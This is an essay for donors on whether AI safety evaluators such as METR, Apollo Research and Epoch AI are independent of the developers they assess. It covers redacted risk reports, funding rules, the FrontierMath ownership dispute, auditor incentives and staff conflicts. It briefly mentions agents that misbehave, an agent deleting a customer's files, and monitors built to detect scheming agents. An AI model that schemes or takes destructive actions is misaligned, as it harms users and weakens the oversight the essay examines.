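That month, a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. On December 4, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the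 report at all. He also suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic does not simply redact whatever is embarrassing. In its March review of the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined all five redactions and judged that disclosing any of them would have harmed Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. METR disagreed with one redaction's label and found another not strictly accurate, because Anthropic had labeled a passage as intellectual property when it was commercially sensitive but contained none. But these five redactions were minor, so the review does not show that the later ones, which removed most of the important evidence, were justified.

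A company can also sound more certain in public than it is in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, and said that this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

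That figure matters because Anthropic's policy sets safety goals for models that can fit two years of progress into one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR reached this view with access to the private version of the report, and a reader of the public version would have had less reason to suspect that the threshold had been crossed.

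The third common reason for secrecy is that it encourages candor. In its June report to donors, METR (2026) analyzed incidents of agents misbehaving, some of which companies had reported to it privately. Companies would probably report fewer incidents if METR had to publish every one. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR has acknowledged the related danger that a developer that must disclose the risks it discovers has a reason to avoid discovering them.

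Security and trade secrets justify withholding the content of a recommendation, but seldom how many recommendations an evaluator made or how many the developer accepted. Protecting candor is a better reason to withhold those numbers, since a developer might stop asking for advice if every refusal counted against it in public. Even then, an evaluator could combine the figures for several developers or publish them a year late.

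Secrecy leaves donors without a way to tell a good evaluator from a compliant one, a point made in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that if evaluators had to explain their evidence and methods, outside scientists could see which ones were competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing overly friendly ones. Secrecy may also reduce an evaluator's influence on other companies. For social and legal reasons, competitors can't easily share detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents.

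### Partial remedies

Standard disclosure terms would help because evaluators' terms now vary between projects, even with the same company. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced much better terms for the METR team that now has employee-like access. Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, quotes the company as saying that it can't veto METR's publications and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance.

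| METR's work in 2026 | Could the company block publication? | What could it redact? | What could readers learn about redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | No, but it could leave silently at an earlier stage | Any non-public information about itself | Which ones METR considered highly relevant |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Yes | Any part | That there were none |
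| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November | — | Any non-public information | Whether METR's findings depended on them |
| Employee-like access at Anthropic, announced in October | No | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures | Whether METR considers them justified |

METR did the November assessment under weaker terms than those Anthropic announced in October, probably because it had begun the work in August. The new terms may also help less than they seem to, because a company that interpreted "model architectures" broadly could still remove a lot of technical evidence.

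None of these terms requires a developer to reveal what it did with an evaluator's advice. A standard agreement could require both sides to disclose that the project exists, what it covers, how many recommendations the evaluator made, and how many the developer accepted. It could also require them to name the participants at the start, so that none could drop out silently. Some developers would then refuse to take part, at least while their competitors could get easier terms elsewhere. Evaluators would therefore have to insist on the standard together, and donors could encourage them by making the standard a condition of their grants.

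Even knowing just the total number of recommendations would help. In the earlier example, if a donor knows that there were 20 recommendations, including five known acceptances and one known rejection, the true acceptance rate must be between 25% and 95%. This is a wide range, but it would stop the donor from relying on the 83%.

**Statements of what is missing** place little burden on developers, and METR already uses them. They work best when the evaluator describes each redaction and judges whether it was justified, as METR did with the five redactions in March. They work less well when most of the evidence is missing. Brinsa reports that METR thought the November redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". These statements usually concern evidence about risk, so a donor can't learn from them whether the developer followed any advice.

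Evaluators can also publish a record of how their conclusions changed. When Anthropic prepared revisions to its February Risk Report, METR published both its original and its updated review, with an appendix describing the differences. Readers could see what METR had thought before the company responded.

**Delayed publication** suits secrets that expire. A model's existence stops being secret when the developer releases it, and a security flaw becomes much safer to describe once engineers have fixed it. Waiting 12 months for a list of recommendations and outcomes does little harm to a donor deciding whether to renew a three-year grant, but a lot to a legislator who needs a warning about a current model. The evaluator should get the publication date into the contract at the start, because a developer that rejected good advice won't want to publish that later. Some training methods may stay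 valuable for longer than a year, so the list might still need redactions.

**A trusted reader** could check an evaluator's record on behalf of its funders. Several funders would jointly choose the reader, who would work for neither the evaluator nor the developers. The reader would sign the confidentiality agreements, read the evaluator's advice and the developers' replies, and tell the funders only a few agreed facts. In the earlier example, the reader could report that the developer had accepted six of 20 recommendations and that the public account was misleading, without describing any of the recommendations.

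METR already does something similar for readers of Anthropic's reports. It received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of the company's first sabotage report for its 2025 review (METR, 2025). According to PulseAugur, METR's transparency proposal also includes sharing information through trusted intermediaries.

Developers might refuse. Anthropic has just turned down a parliamentary committee's request for evidence about how fast the company's research was progressing, and the committee has far more authority than a group of donors. But the funders' reader would need to see only the evaluator's advice and what the developer did about it, which is a smaller request. A developer that had acted on the advice would also have less reason to refuse.

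Funders would still have to trust the reader's judgment, for example on whether a developer that carried out half of a recommendation accepted it. In a field as small as AI safety, it would also be hard to find a reader who understands the work but has no friends at the evaluator or the developer.

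## What does it show when a developer pays a safety organization?

A payment shows that somebody at the developer wanted what the safety organization was selling. The company may have wanted to find dangers in its models, but it may also have wanted a harder test for its researchers or a report to show a regulator. Payment also gives the organization something to lose if it displeases the company. The form of the payment determines how much a donor can learn from it and how much it should worry them.

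| Form of support | What it shows about demand | What it does to independence |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for a service | The company wanted this work at this price | The organization may go easy on the company to win the next contract |
| Grant from a developer | The company liked the organization or its topic, or wanted credit for giving | The company can stop giving without having to explain why |
| Grant from a pooled industry fund | The fund's reviewers liked the project, which reveals little about any one company | No single company can easily punish a grantee, but the companies share many interests |
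| Free computing or model use | Not much, because it probably costs the company far less than the list price | The organization may come to rely on something only the company can supply |
| Donations from developers' staff | People who may know the work well think highly of it | The donors may own shares in a company that the organization evaluates |

### METR's and Apollo Research's rules on money

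METR accepts no money from AI companies. Besides donations, it has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. It now also refuses donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. In an older appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR said it was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The new rule probably costs METR a lot of money, since the companies it evaluates employ many well-paid people who worry about AI.

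METR still makes what it calls "significant" use of free tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell model use, for evaluations, research and engineering. In the older appeal, METR listed free access among its conflicting incentives and noted that several companies provided it for research even when METR was not evaluating their models.

The money involved is probably a smaller problem than METR's dependence on developers for access. The free access that investigators used in the Hugging Face case was worth less than 1% of what donors had recently promised METR over six months. METR could remove part of the conflict of interest by paying the list price for public models, at least in its ordinary research. But nobody sells access to unreleased models, so METR would still need developers to grant it.

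Apollo Research charges developers for its work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation, as in larger and older industries, and that Apollo should generally ask for a fair market price until better arrangements exist. Four rules limit the resulting conflicts:

1. Apollo accepts no work whose pay depends on the outcome.
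2. It accepts no "miscellaneous grants or investments" from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, outside the contracts for those evaluations.
3. It excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organization from evaluating that organization.
4. It accepts no work that would misrepresent its research or results.

Charging helps donors. When METR tests a model for free, its donors pay for something that a very rich company could easily afford. If Apollo charges for a test instead, donors can spend their money on work that no company would buy.

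The first rule covers the current fee but not the next one. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $500,000 a year, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing next year's contract from 10% to 40%. The report would then cost the evaluator $150,000 on average, even though this year's fee is fixed. METR faces a similar penalty, since an annoyed developer can refuse it access. But METR could still pay its staff, while an organization that depended on fees might have to lay off some of its employees.

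### Why Apollo became a company

Apollo Research operated under a fiscal sponsor, a nonprofit that handles legal and financial matters for smaller projects, until January 2026, when it left to become a public benefit corporation. Apollo said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It also set up a separate team to sell safety products, starting with software that monitors AI coding agents.

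Apollo raised a seed round (an early sale of shares in a start-up) to pay for the products. The investment firm 50Y led the round, and nine others took part, including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. None of the ten is a frontier developer, so the round is consistent with Apollo's second rule. Philanthropy still pays for Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

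As a safeguard, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo is the first. Mission directors will hold one of the board's current three seats, and two when it grows to six. The other directors could outvote them unless they have a veto. Apollo has not announced one, though it is working on further safeguards. It also hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to move from the nonprofit to the new company. The new company paid the nonprofit that amount, so investors did not get donor-funded work for free.

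The products create a conflict that Apollo's four published rules don't cover, because the second rule restricts grants and investments but not sales. Apollo is looking for customers among the companies that lead in building or using AI agents, including some developers it evaluates. If Apollo found a developer's monitoring inadequate, it could sell the developer a replacement. If the developer already used Apollo's software, Apollo would be judging its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about evaluators who helped design the safeguards they review. She runs an auditing firm and would benefit from stricter rules about who may audit, but her warning is sensible.

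### Is demand evidence of usefulness?

Demand for Apollo's work is some evidence that developers find it useful, since companies don't usually keep buying research they learn nothing from. Developers also have commercial reasons to want agents that obey instructions. An agent that deletes a customer's files is bad for business, as well as a minor warning sign about whether developers can control their agents.

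However, a developer has much less reason to pay for protection against harms that fall mostly on other people. Suppose a test would reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The test is worth $100 million to society. If the developer would bear only $5 billion of the damage, the test is worth $5 million to the developer. It would refuse to pay $10 million for the test, although society would gain ten times that amount. A safety organization that chose its work by what developers would pay for would therefore do too little of the work that matters most for preventing catastrophes.

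Developers also pay for things that have little to do with safety, such as a favorable report or a better way to measure their progress. Demand can also grow faster than anyone's ability to do the work well. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A donor should find out what the developer bought before treating the sale as a success for safety.

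### What OpenAI bought from Epoch AI

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, shows why the details of a purchase matter. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, created it with OpenAI's money. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others.

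The public knew none of this when Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch had asked for permission but received it only shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model in December. o3 scored just over 25% on the benchmark, while other leading models scored below 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch then disclosed the funding, but did not yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the answers.

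A contractor complained on LessWrong that mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and blamed the contract. Epoch later accepted more of the blame, explaining that the contract had stopped it from naming OpenAI in public, but that it could have told the mathematicians an AI company was paying and had not told many of them.

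The arrangement also made o3's score harder to trust. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that exposed the arrangement, Epoch wrote that it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. OpenAI denied using them to guide o3's development. The Decoder quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed OpenAI's score but said that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the 50 problems with hidden solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that even this test would be compromised, because OpenAI would own those problems too and see them in advance. Even without the solutions, OpenAI could work them out from the problems.

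Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without waiting for complaints. These are good changes to disclosure, but OpenAI kept the problems it had bought and commissioned Epoch to write even harder ones.

OpenAI clearly valued the work, but a developer would want a reliable test of mathematical ability whether or not it cared about safety, because its researchers need to know which training methods work. The trouble came from OpenAI's ownership of the test and its control over when Epoch could name its funder. Apollo's ban on pay that depends on results would not have prevented this, since nothing suggests that Epoch's fee depended on anyone's score.

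### Grants from a pooled fund

Companies can also pay into a common fund and let someone else choose who gets the money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did this in late 2023 when they helped set up the AI Safety Fund, which started with over $10 million. The four companies are the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Philanthropists also contributed, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

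The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who received more than $5 million in total. Apollo received one of the grants for work on monitors that detect scheming in AI agents from their visible behavior.

The grant fits a literal reading of Apollo's rules. Apollo evaluates OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but doesn't evaluate the Forum, and a grant for a specified project is arguably not "miscellaneous". The grant fits the purpose of the rule less well, because some of the money came from companies that Apollo evaluates. The Forum announced the grant sometime after June 2025 and Apollo published its rules that November, so Apollo may also have accepted the grant before it had settled on the rules.

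How much this matters depends on who controls the fund. An independent nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first, so a single unhappy company would have had trouble cutting off a grantee. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. Since then the Forum, which is the companies' own association, has run the fund directly and decided how to spend what is left. The average grant is roughly $450,000, which is unlikely to give the fund much influence over an organization with investors and other customers but could matter a great deal to a small research group.

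Apollo could remove the doubt by stating whether its second rule covers funds that developers finance jointly. Winning the grant is decent evidence that reviewers thought the project better than most of the others, but it doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic wanted the monitors or would use them.

### When polluters hired their own auditors

Some of the best evidence on auditors who depend on the companies they audit comes from a study in the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year to measure its pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Under rules that looked strict, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates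 for false reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around two cities. By random assignment, 240 plants stayed in the old system and 233 entered a new one for two years. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
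- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

In the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. Many of these readings fell just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, polluted less.

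Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and their reports were more accurate under the new one. So the improvement came largely from changing the auditors' incentives, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Plants in the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The plants were buying a document that satisfied the law, and inventing the numbers was the cheapest way to produce one.

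This is a warning for Apollo's policy of charging a fair market price, because the market price in Gujarat was too low to pay for honest work. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, raises the same concern about AI and argues that careful auditors need protection from careless ones who charge less. The auditor would benefit from that protection, but Gujarat shows that the danger is real. A donor who knows what an evaluator charged for a test can ask whether that was enough to cover the staff time and computing it needed.

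The experiment doesn't show whether METR's policy of refusing payment is enough on its own. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect, and they argue that the changes reinforce one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help an auditor find work even with outside checks. METR takes no fee, but developers still choose whether to give it access, so being lenient could help it gain access.

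Other differences make the Gujarat experiment a poor guide to how often AI evaluators mislead the public. METR and Apollo publish many of their findings under their own names, and their donors and staff care whether the findings are true. The Gujarat regulator barely read the audits it received. AI developers also have fewer evaluators to choose from than the Gujarat plants had auditors, 42 of which took part in the experiment's first year alone. This makes it harder for a developer to find a lenient evaluator, but it also makes random assignment harder.

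Checking the results would be the hardest part to copy. A second technician can measure the same chimney with the same equipment, but evaluators have no agreed way to measure whether a model would scheme. They could still repeat a random sample of each other's tests, which would catch careless work but not a mistake they share. The plants cleaned up because a regulator could fine them or shut them down, so an honest report about an AI model may change little if nobody can punish the developer for ignoring it.

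### When developers have to hire an auditor

Paying an auditor is a weaker sign of interest in safety when the law requires the audit. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins points out that California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

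The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo a yearly audit from January 1, 2028. The auditor must have relevant expertise and be given access to all the material it reasonably needs. It reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. Compliance includes following the developer's own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

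Illinois's rules on paying auditors are much like Apollo's. The developer may pay the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a company that sells monitoring software to a developer could also audit it. The Illinois rules leave more decisions to the company under audit than the experiment in Gujarat did.

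| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| Can pay depend on a favorable result? | It could in practice | No | No |
| Does anyone repeat the auditor's work? | Rarely | Yes, for 20% of readings | The act doesn't require it |

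Developers must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact it first. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. Illinois officials may therefore find it hard to tell a careful audit from a careless one.

Under a much earlier federal deadline, six companies that signed the White House Accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on the last day. Desai adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest.

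Two of the six had named outside evaluators well before the December deadline was set. Anthropic picked the consulting company Accenture in September. *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* (Chen, 2026) described this as the first step in the Anthropic chief executive's plan to slow AI development. By mid-October, Anthropic was also working with METR and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce in November. The pledge already explains why Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would hire an evaluator, so what matters is whom they choose and on what terms.

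Unlike the accord, Anthropic has set a standard for its own evaluators, who should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Applying this standard takes some judgment. SecureBio received one of the AI Safety Fund's 11 grants, so a little of its money may have come from Anthropic. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but much of its work would be harder without Anthropic's free tokens and impossible without access to the company's unreleased models.

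## Which way does influence run when staff move between safety organizations and developers?

Influence can run both ways, sometimes through the same person. Holden Karnofsky helped invent responsible scaling policies (RSPs), went to work on Anthropic's, and then led the rewrite that removed its implied promise to pause. A donor who hears only that people from the safety field now work at a developer can't tell which way influence runs.

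A move can have several effects:

- The new employee brings ideas into the developer and argues for them in meetings that no outsider attends.
- Someone who leaves a developer takes along knowledge of how it trains models and makes decisions.
- Former colleagues keep talking to each other, which gives a safety organization informal contact with the company. Embedded evaluators get some of this contact without changing employers.
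- A safety organization loses somebody it may struggle to replace.
- People who hope to work for a developer soften their criticism of it.

Softened criticism is the hardest effect to detect, because nobody else sees the sentence that an evaluator decided to leave out.

### Karnofsky's move to Anthropic

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. In 2023 he worked with METR to develop RSPs and pitch them to companies. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, he was also a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he wrote about such voluntary commitments. About a year after Anthropic adopted its first RSP, he began spending much of his time advising the company, and he joined full-time in January 2025. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband to work on the company’s AI* (Mathews and Goldman,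 2025) reported that Anthropic had not announced the hire but confirmed that he was working on its RSP.

Karnofsky's move to Anthropic could explain how the company carried out its RSP, but not why it adopted one, since the RSP was already in place when he began advising the company. He advised teams on what the commitments required and worked on the company's report about its safeguards. A safety organization could reasonably cite this as a case of someone bringing an idea to a developer and working to make it succeed there.

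The same career also supports the opposite claim, that employers change the views of the people they hire. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that he had been pushing for the changes for about a year, which means he started around the time he became a full-time employee. He said that binding commitments were harder to get right than he had believed, and that the 2023 proposal was based on overly high expectations of tests for dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments he wanted to drop.

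But Karnofsky didn't reverse his position on every point. He says he never wanted careful companies to slow down alone, and METR's 2023 post contained an exception for competition, which Anthropic narrowed to extreme emergencies. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic cited an earlier report in which Karnofsky described commitments to delay AI development if safeguards were not ready. The report also suggested an escape clause in case a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. On this point, Karnofsky may have brought Anthropic's policy closer to what he had always intended.

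Some other Anthropic staff had understood the policy more strictly. Oliver Habryka wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. He was more satisfied with Karnofsky's statements, which he thought had been consistent.

Karnofsky also has a large conflict of interest. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One commenter was astonished that people had written such long replies to his post without mentioning this. The conflict is a good reason to look for other evidence about whether the new policy is better. It explains less fully why his views changed, because he had close ties to Anthropic's founders long before he joined the company. But the stakes had grown, since investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion by early 2025 and its promise to pause was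 becoming more likely to hurt the company.

Karnofsky attributes his change of mind to what he saw at Anthropic, such as the pressure to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities. An employee learns things that outsiders can't, but also has more reasons to agree with the employer. Karnofsky gained the inside knowledge and the reasons to agree at about the same time, so the timing of his change of mind can't show which one led to it.

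### What former insiders take with them

Some of METR's staff have made the opposite move. Beth Barnes, its founder, was an alignment researcher at OpenAI in 2019. Chris Painter, now also at METR, worked part-time with her there on debate, a proposed way to supervise AI models by having them argue against each other. This experience probably helped METR work out what to ask developers for. Barnes may also have kept useful contacts at OpenAI, which would make METR's later access to the company's models slightly weaker evidence of its expertise.

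*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the value of contacts from that of expertise by studying American lobbyists who had previously worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist knew as much about politics as before but had lost a powerful contact. The lobbyist's revenue fell by 24% on average, and the fall was immediate and lasting. More senior politicians were worth more to their former staff (Draca, 2012, *The revolving door*).

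*The Value of Political Connections* (2010), a blog post about an earlier version of the study, notes that lobbyists' revenue was not already declining before the senators left. Revenue also fell sharply in a small group of cases where the departure was unexpected. Both findings make it less likely that revenue fell because a senator's scandal or election loss hurt the lobbyist's business in other ways.

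The 24% fall is much better evidence than a simple comparison of pay. According to the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, former congressional staffers each brought in about $350,000 a year as lobbyists, while lobbyists without government experience brought in $170,000. But the former staffers might have earned more because they were more capable. Ability can't explain the fall, because lobbyists don't become less capable when a former boss retires.

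Draca and his colleagues measured what clients paid lobbyists. They had no direct evidence that the lobbyists won better laws for their clients, though they thought the clients must have believed they did. A developer that hires from METR may similarly be paying for contacts or reputation without giving the new employee any say over its models.

Draca also suggests that the chance to sell contacts later could affect who goes into public service and how long they stay. If researchers see an evaluator as a route to a well-paid job at a developer, the evaluator will attract some people who are good at staying on friendly terms with developers. A donor could ask what share of an evaluator's staff leave for companies it evaluates, and whether it stops staff from evaluating a company once they start discussing a job there.

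### Has METR used up the field's talent?

Barnes argued in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that safety-focused people should generally stay out of frontier AI companies. METR has told donors that it needs to hire people who might otherwise work at developers. Habryka complained that METR had drawn too many people away from other independent work, which led to an argument in 2026 about how many experienced safety researchers METR employed.

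Barnes first estimated that only two or three of METR's current employees had been working full-time on technical AI safety when they joined. A critic recognized about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been around the field for four to eight years, and listed 14. Barnes replied that she had left out people who had worked in grant-making or policy, come straight from university, or done only internships and part-time projects. She also added David Rein, whom the critic had missed, as the clearest example of someone who had been working full-time on technical safety when he joined.

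| Who counts as experienced safety staff? | Number at METR |
|---|---|
| People in full-time technical safety jobs, in Barnes's first estimate | 2 or 3 |
| People Barnes accepted after going through the names | 4, or 6 with two doubtful cases |
| Anyone with a substantial history in the field, including Rein | 15 |

Barnes admitted that she had earlier worded her claim too strongly, but she still thought METR had done little harm to the supply of technical researchers. She contrasted it with Anthropic, where she named from memory 30 people with several years of experience in technical safety work, and expected to be wrong about roughly two. Another commenter agreed that METR's effect was small and called Anthropic's "massive".

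That comparison also depends on who is counted. Of the 30 people Barnes named at Anthropic, 21 had come from safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine from universities or nonprofits. For a donor worried about the loss of independent researchers, nine is the more relevant number, because the other 21 already worked for developers. Their moves may still be a serious loss to Anthropic's rivals. A researcher who joins METR from another nonprofit remains outside the developers, unlike one who joins Anthropic.

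Habryka accepted that METR had absorbed less talent than Anthropic or OpenAI, but he had not meant to count only technical researchers. He thought people who can start organizations or communicate well are more valuable to the field, and METR employs several. He also thought many people had joined developers to work on RSPs and similar commitments, and guessed that they were now very unlikely to leave. If he is right, METR's idea drew people to developers, and they stayed after Anthropic dropped the part that had attracted them.

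### Are job placements a sign of success?

Organizations that train people for AI safety work often tell donors how many of their trainees found jobs in the field. Apart Research, which runs weekend hackathons and longer research fellowships, reported 26 placements at more than 20 organizations when it asked donors for $954,800 in mid-2025. In its November appeal, it reported 30 placements and listed METR under the heading "Placements at Frontier Labs", although METR is not a developer.

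Apart's representative replied to a donor in *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* and listed employers that included METR, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AI for Animals. The representative also said Apart had been surprised by how important anecdotes were in fundraising and had added more of them to its campaign.

Apart says that an entrepreneur joined METR largely because he took part in a hackathon the two organizations ran together in March 2024. This is plausible, since his background was in physics and robotics and METR was using the event to look for staff. But METR might otherwise have hired somebody just as good. Another participant estimated that Apart's fellowship had saved him one and a half to two years on his way to a research fellowship at Anthropic, which suggests that Apart sped up his career rather than made it possible.

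Thomas-Walters (2026) argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* that a placement adds someone to the field only if the person would not have entered it without the program and the employer would not have found anyone equally good. To illustrate with invented figures, if the first condition held for 40% of placements and the second for 30%, and the two were independent, both would hold for 12%, and Apart's 30 placements would have added between three and four people.

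Apart had raised about $680,000 in the year before its mid-2025 appeal and had averaged roughly ten placements a year, so each placement cost about $65,000. If 12% of placements added someone to the field, each added person would cost about $545,000. These figures overstate the cost of placements because Apart also publishes research, but the cost per added person still depends heavily on two percentages that nobody has measured.

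Thomas-Walters examined 17 training programs, including Apart, and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part. Only two reported how many people had answered the surveys behind their claims. She proposes comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed, and checking 18 months later how many of each group work full-time on AI safety. Programs already have the application scores, and much of the career information is public. Most programs are too small to study alone, so several would have to pool their data. Even then, the comparison would not show whether employers could have hired someone just as good.

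MATS, a large fellowship program for AI safety researchers, replied that its main aim is to get talented people into the field faster, and that some of its results clearly would not have happened without the program. It quoted Apollo Research's Marius Hobbhahn as saying that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". That one case could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements. But 30% of MATS's alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated might well have entered the field another way.

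In a later MATS survey with 123 respondents, 32 alumni credited the program with improving their skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional contacts and 21 with a reference from a mentor. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. A better résumé or reference can help an alumnus beat an equally good applicant without giving the employer a better researcher.

A job at a developer may not be a safety job. In a 2024 survey by MATS, three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, two of them at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Chris Clay, who collected profiles of more than 600 fellowship alumni, roughly estimated that 4.5% worked at frontier developers outside safety teams. Donors therefore need to know what each person was hired to do before they count a placement at Anthropic as a gain for safety.

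### Should safety staff own shares in a developer?

Developers pay many of their employees partly in shares, so a safety researcher who recommends delaying a profitable model may lose money if the company agrees. On LessWrong, a critic challenged a researcher who had joined Anthropic to work on the character of its model Claude and planned to accept shares. The critic thought people who judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose huge sums if they decide it isn't.

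The researcher agreed that the conflict was real but planned to take the shares for now. He wanted to donate some of the money and valued the financial security. He added that refusing shares would not remove every conflict, because an employee might also keep quiet to protect a cash salary.

Another Anthropic employee, who had made a binding pledge to give half his shares to charity, argued that his shares had almost no effect on his decisions and that his friends and colleagues biased him much more. He may be right about himself, but people are poor judges of their own motives, and the evidence about AI risk is usually ambiguous enough for an honest person to rationalize. The influence of colleagues is also a reason to guard against both biases, and the financial one is easier to remove.

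Pledging shares to charity only partly solves the problem. Suppose an employee owns $2 million in shares, pledges half, and then recommends a delay that would cut their value by 10%. The employee's own loss falls from $200,000 to $100,000, but the charities lose the other $100,000. Anthropic matches the pledges of some early employees three to one. If the matching gift is also in shares, the charities' total loss rises to $400,000. The charities, and any employee who cares about them, still have a strong reason to want the company to do well. This is a good argument for METR's refusal to accept donations from developers' employees.

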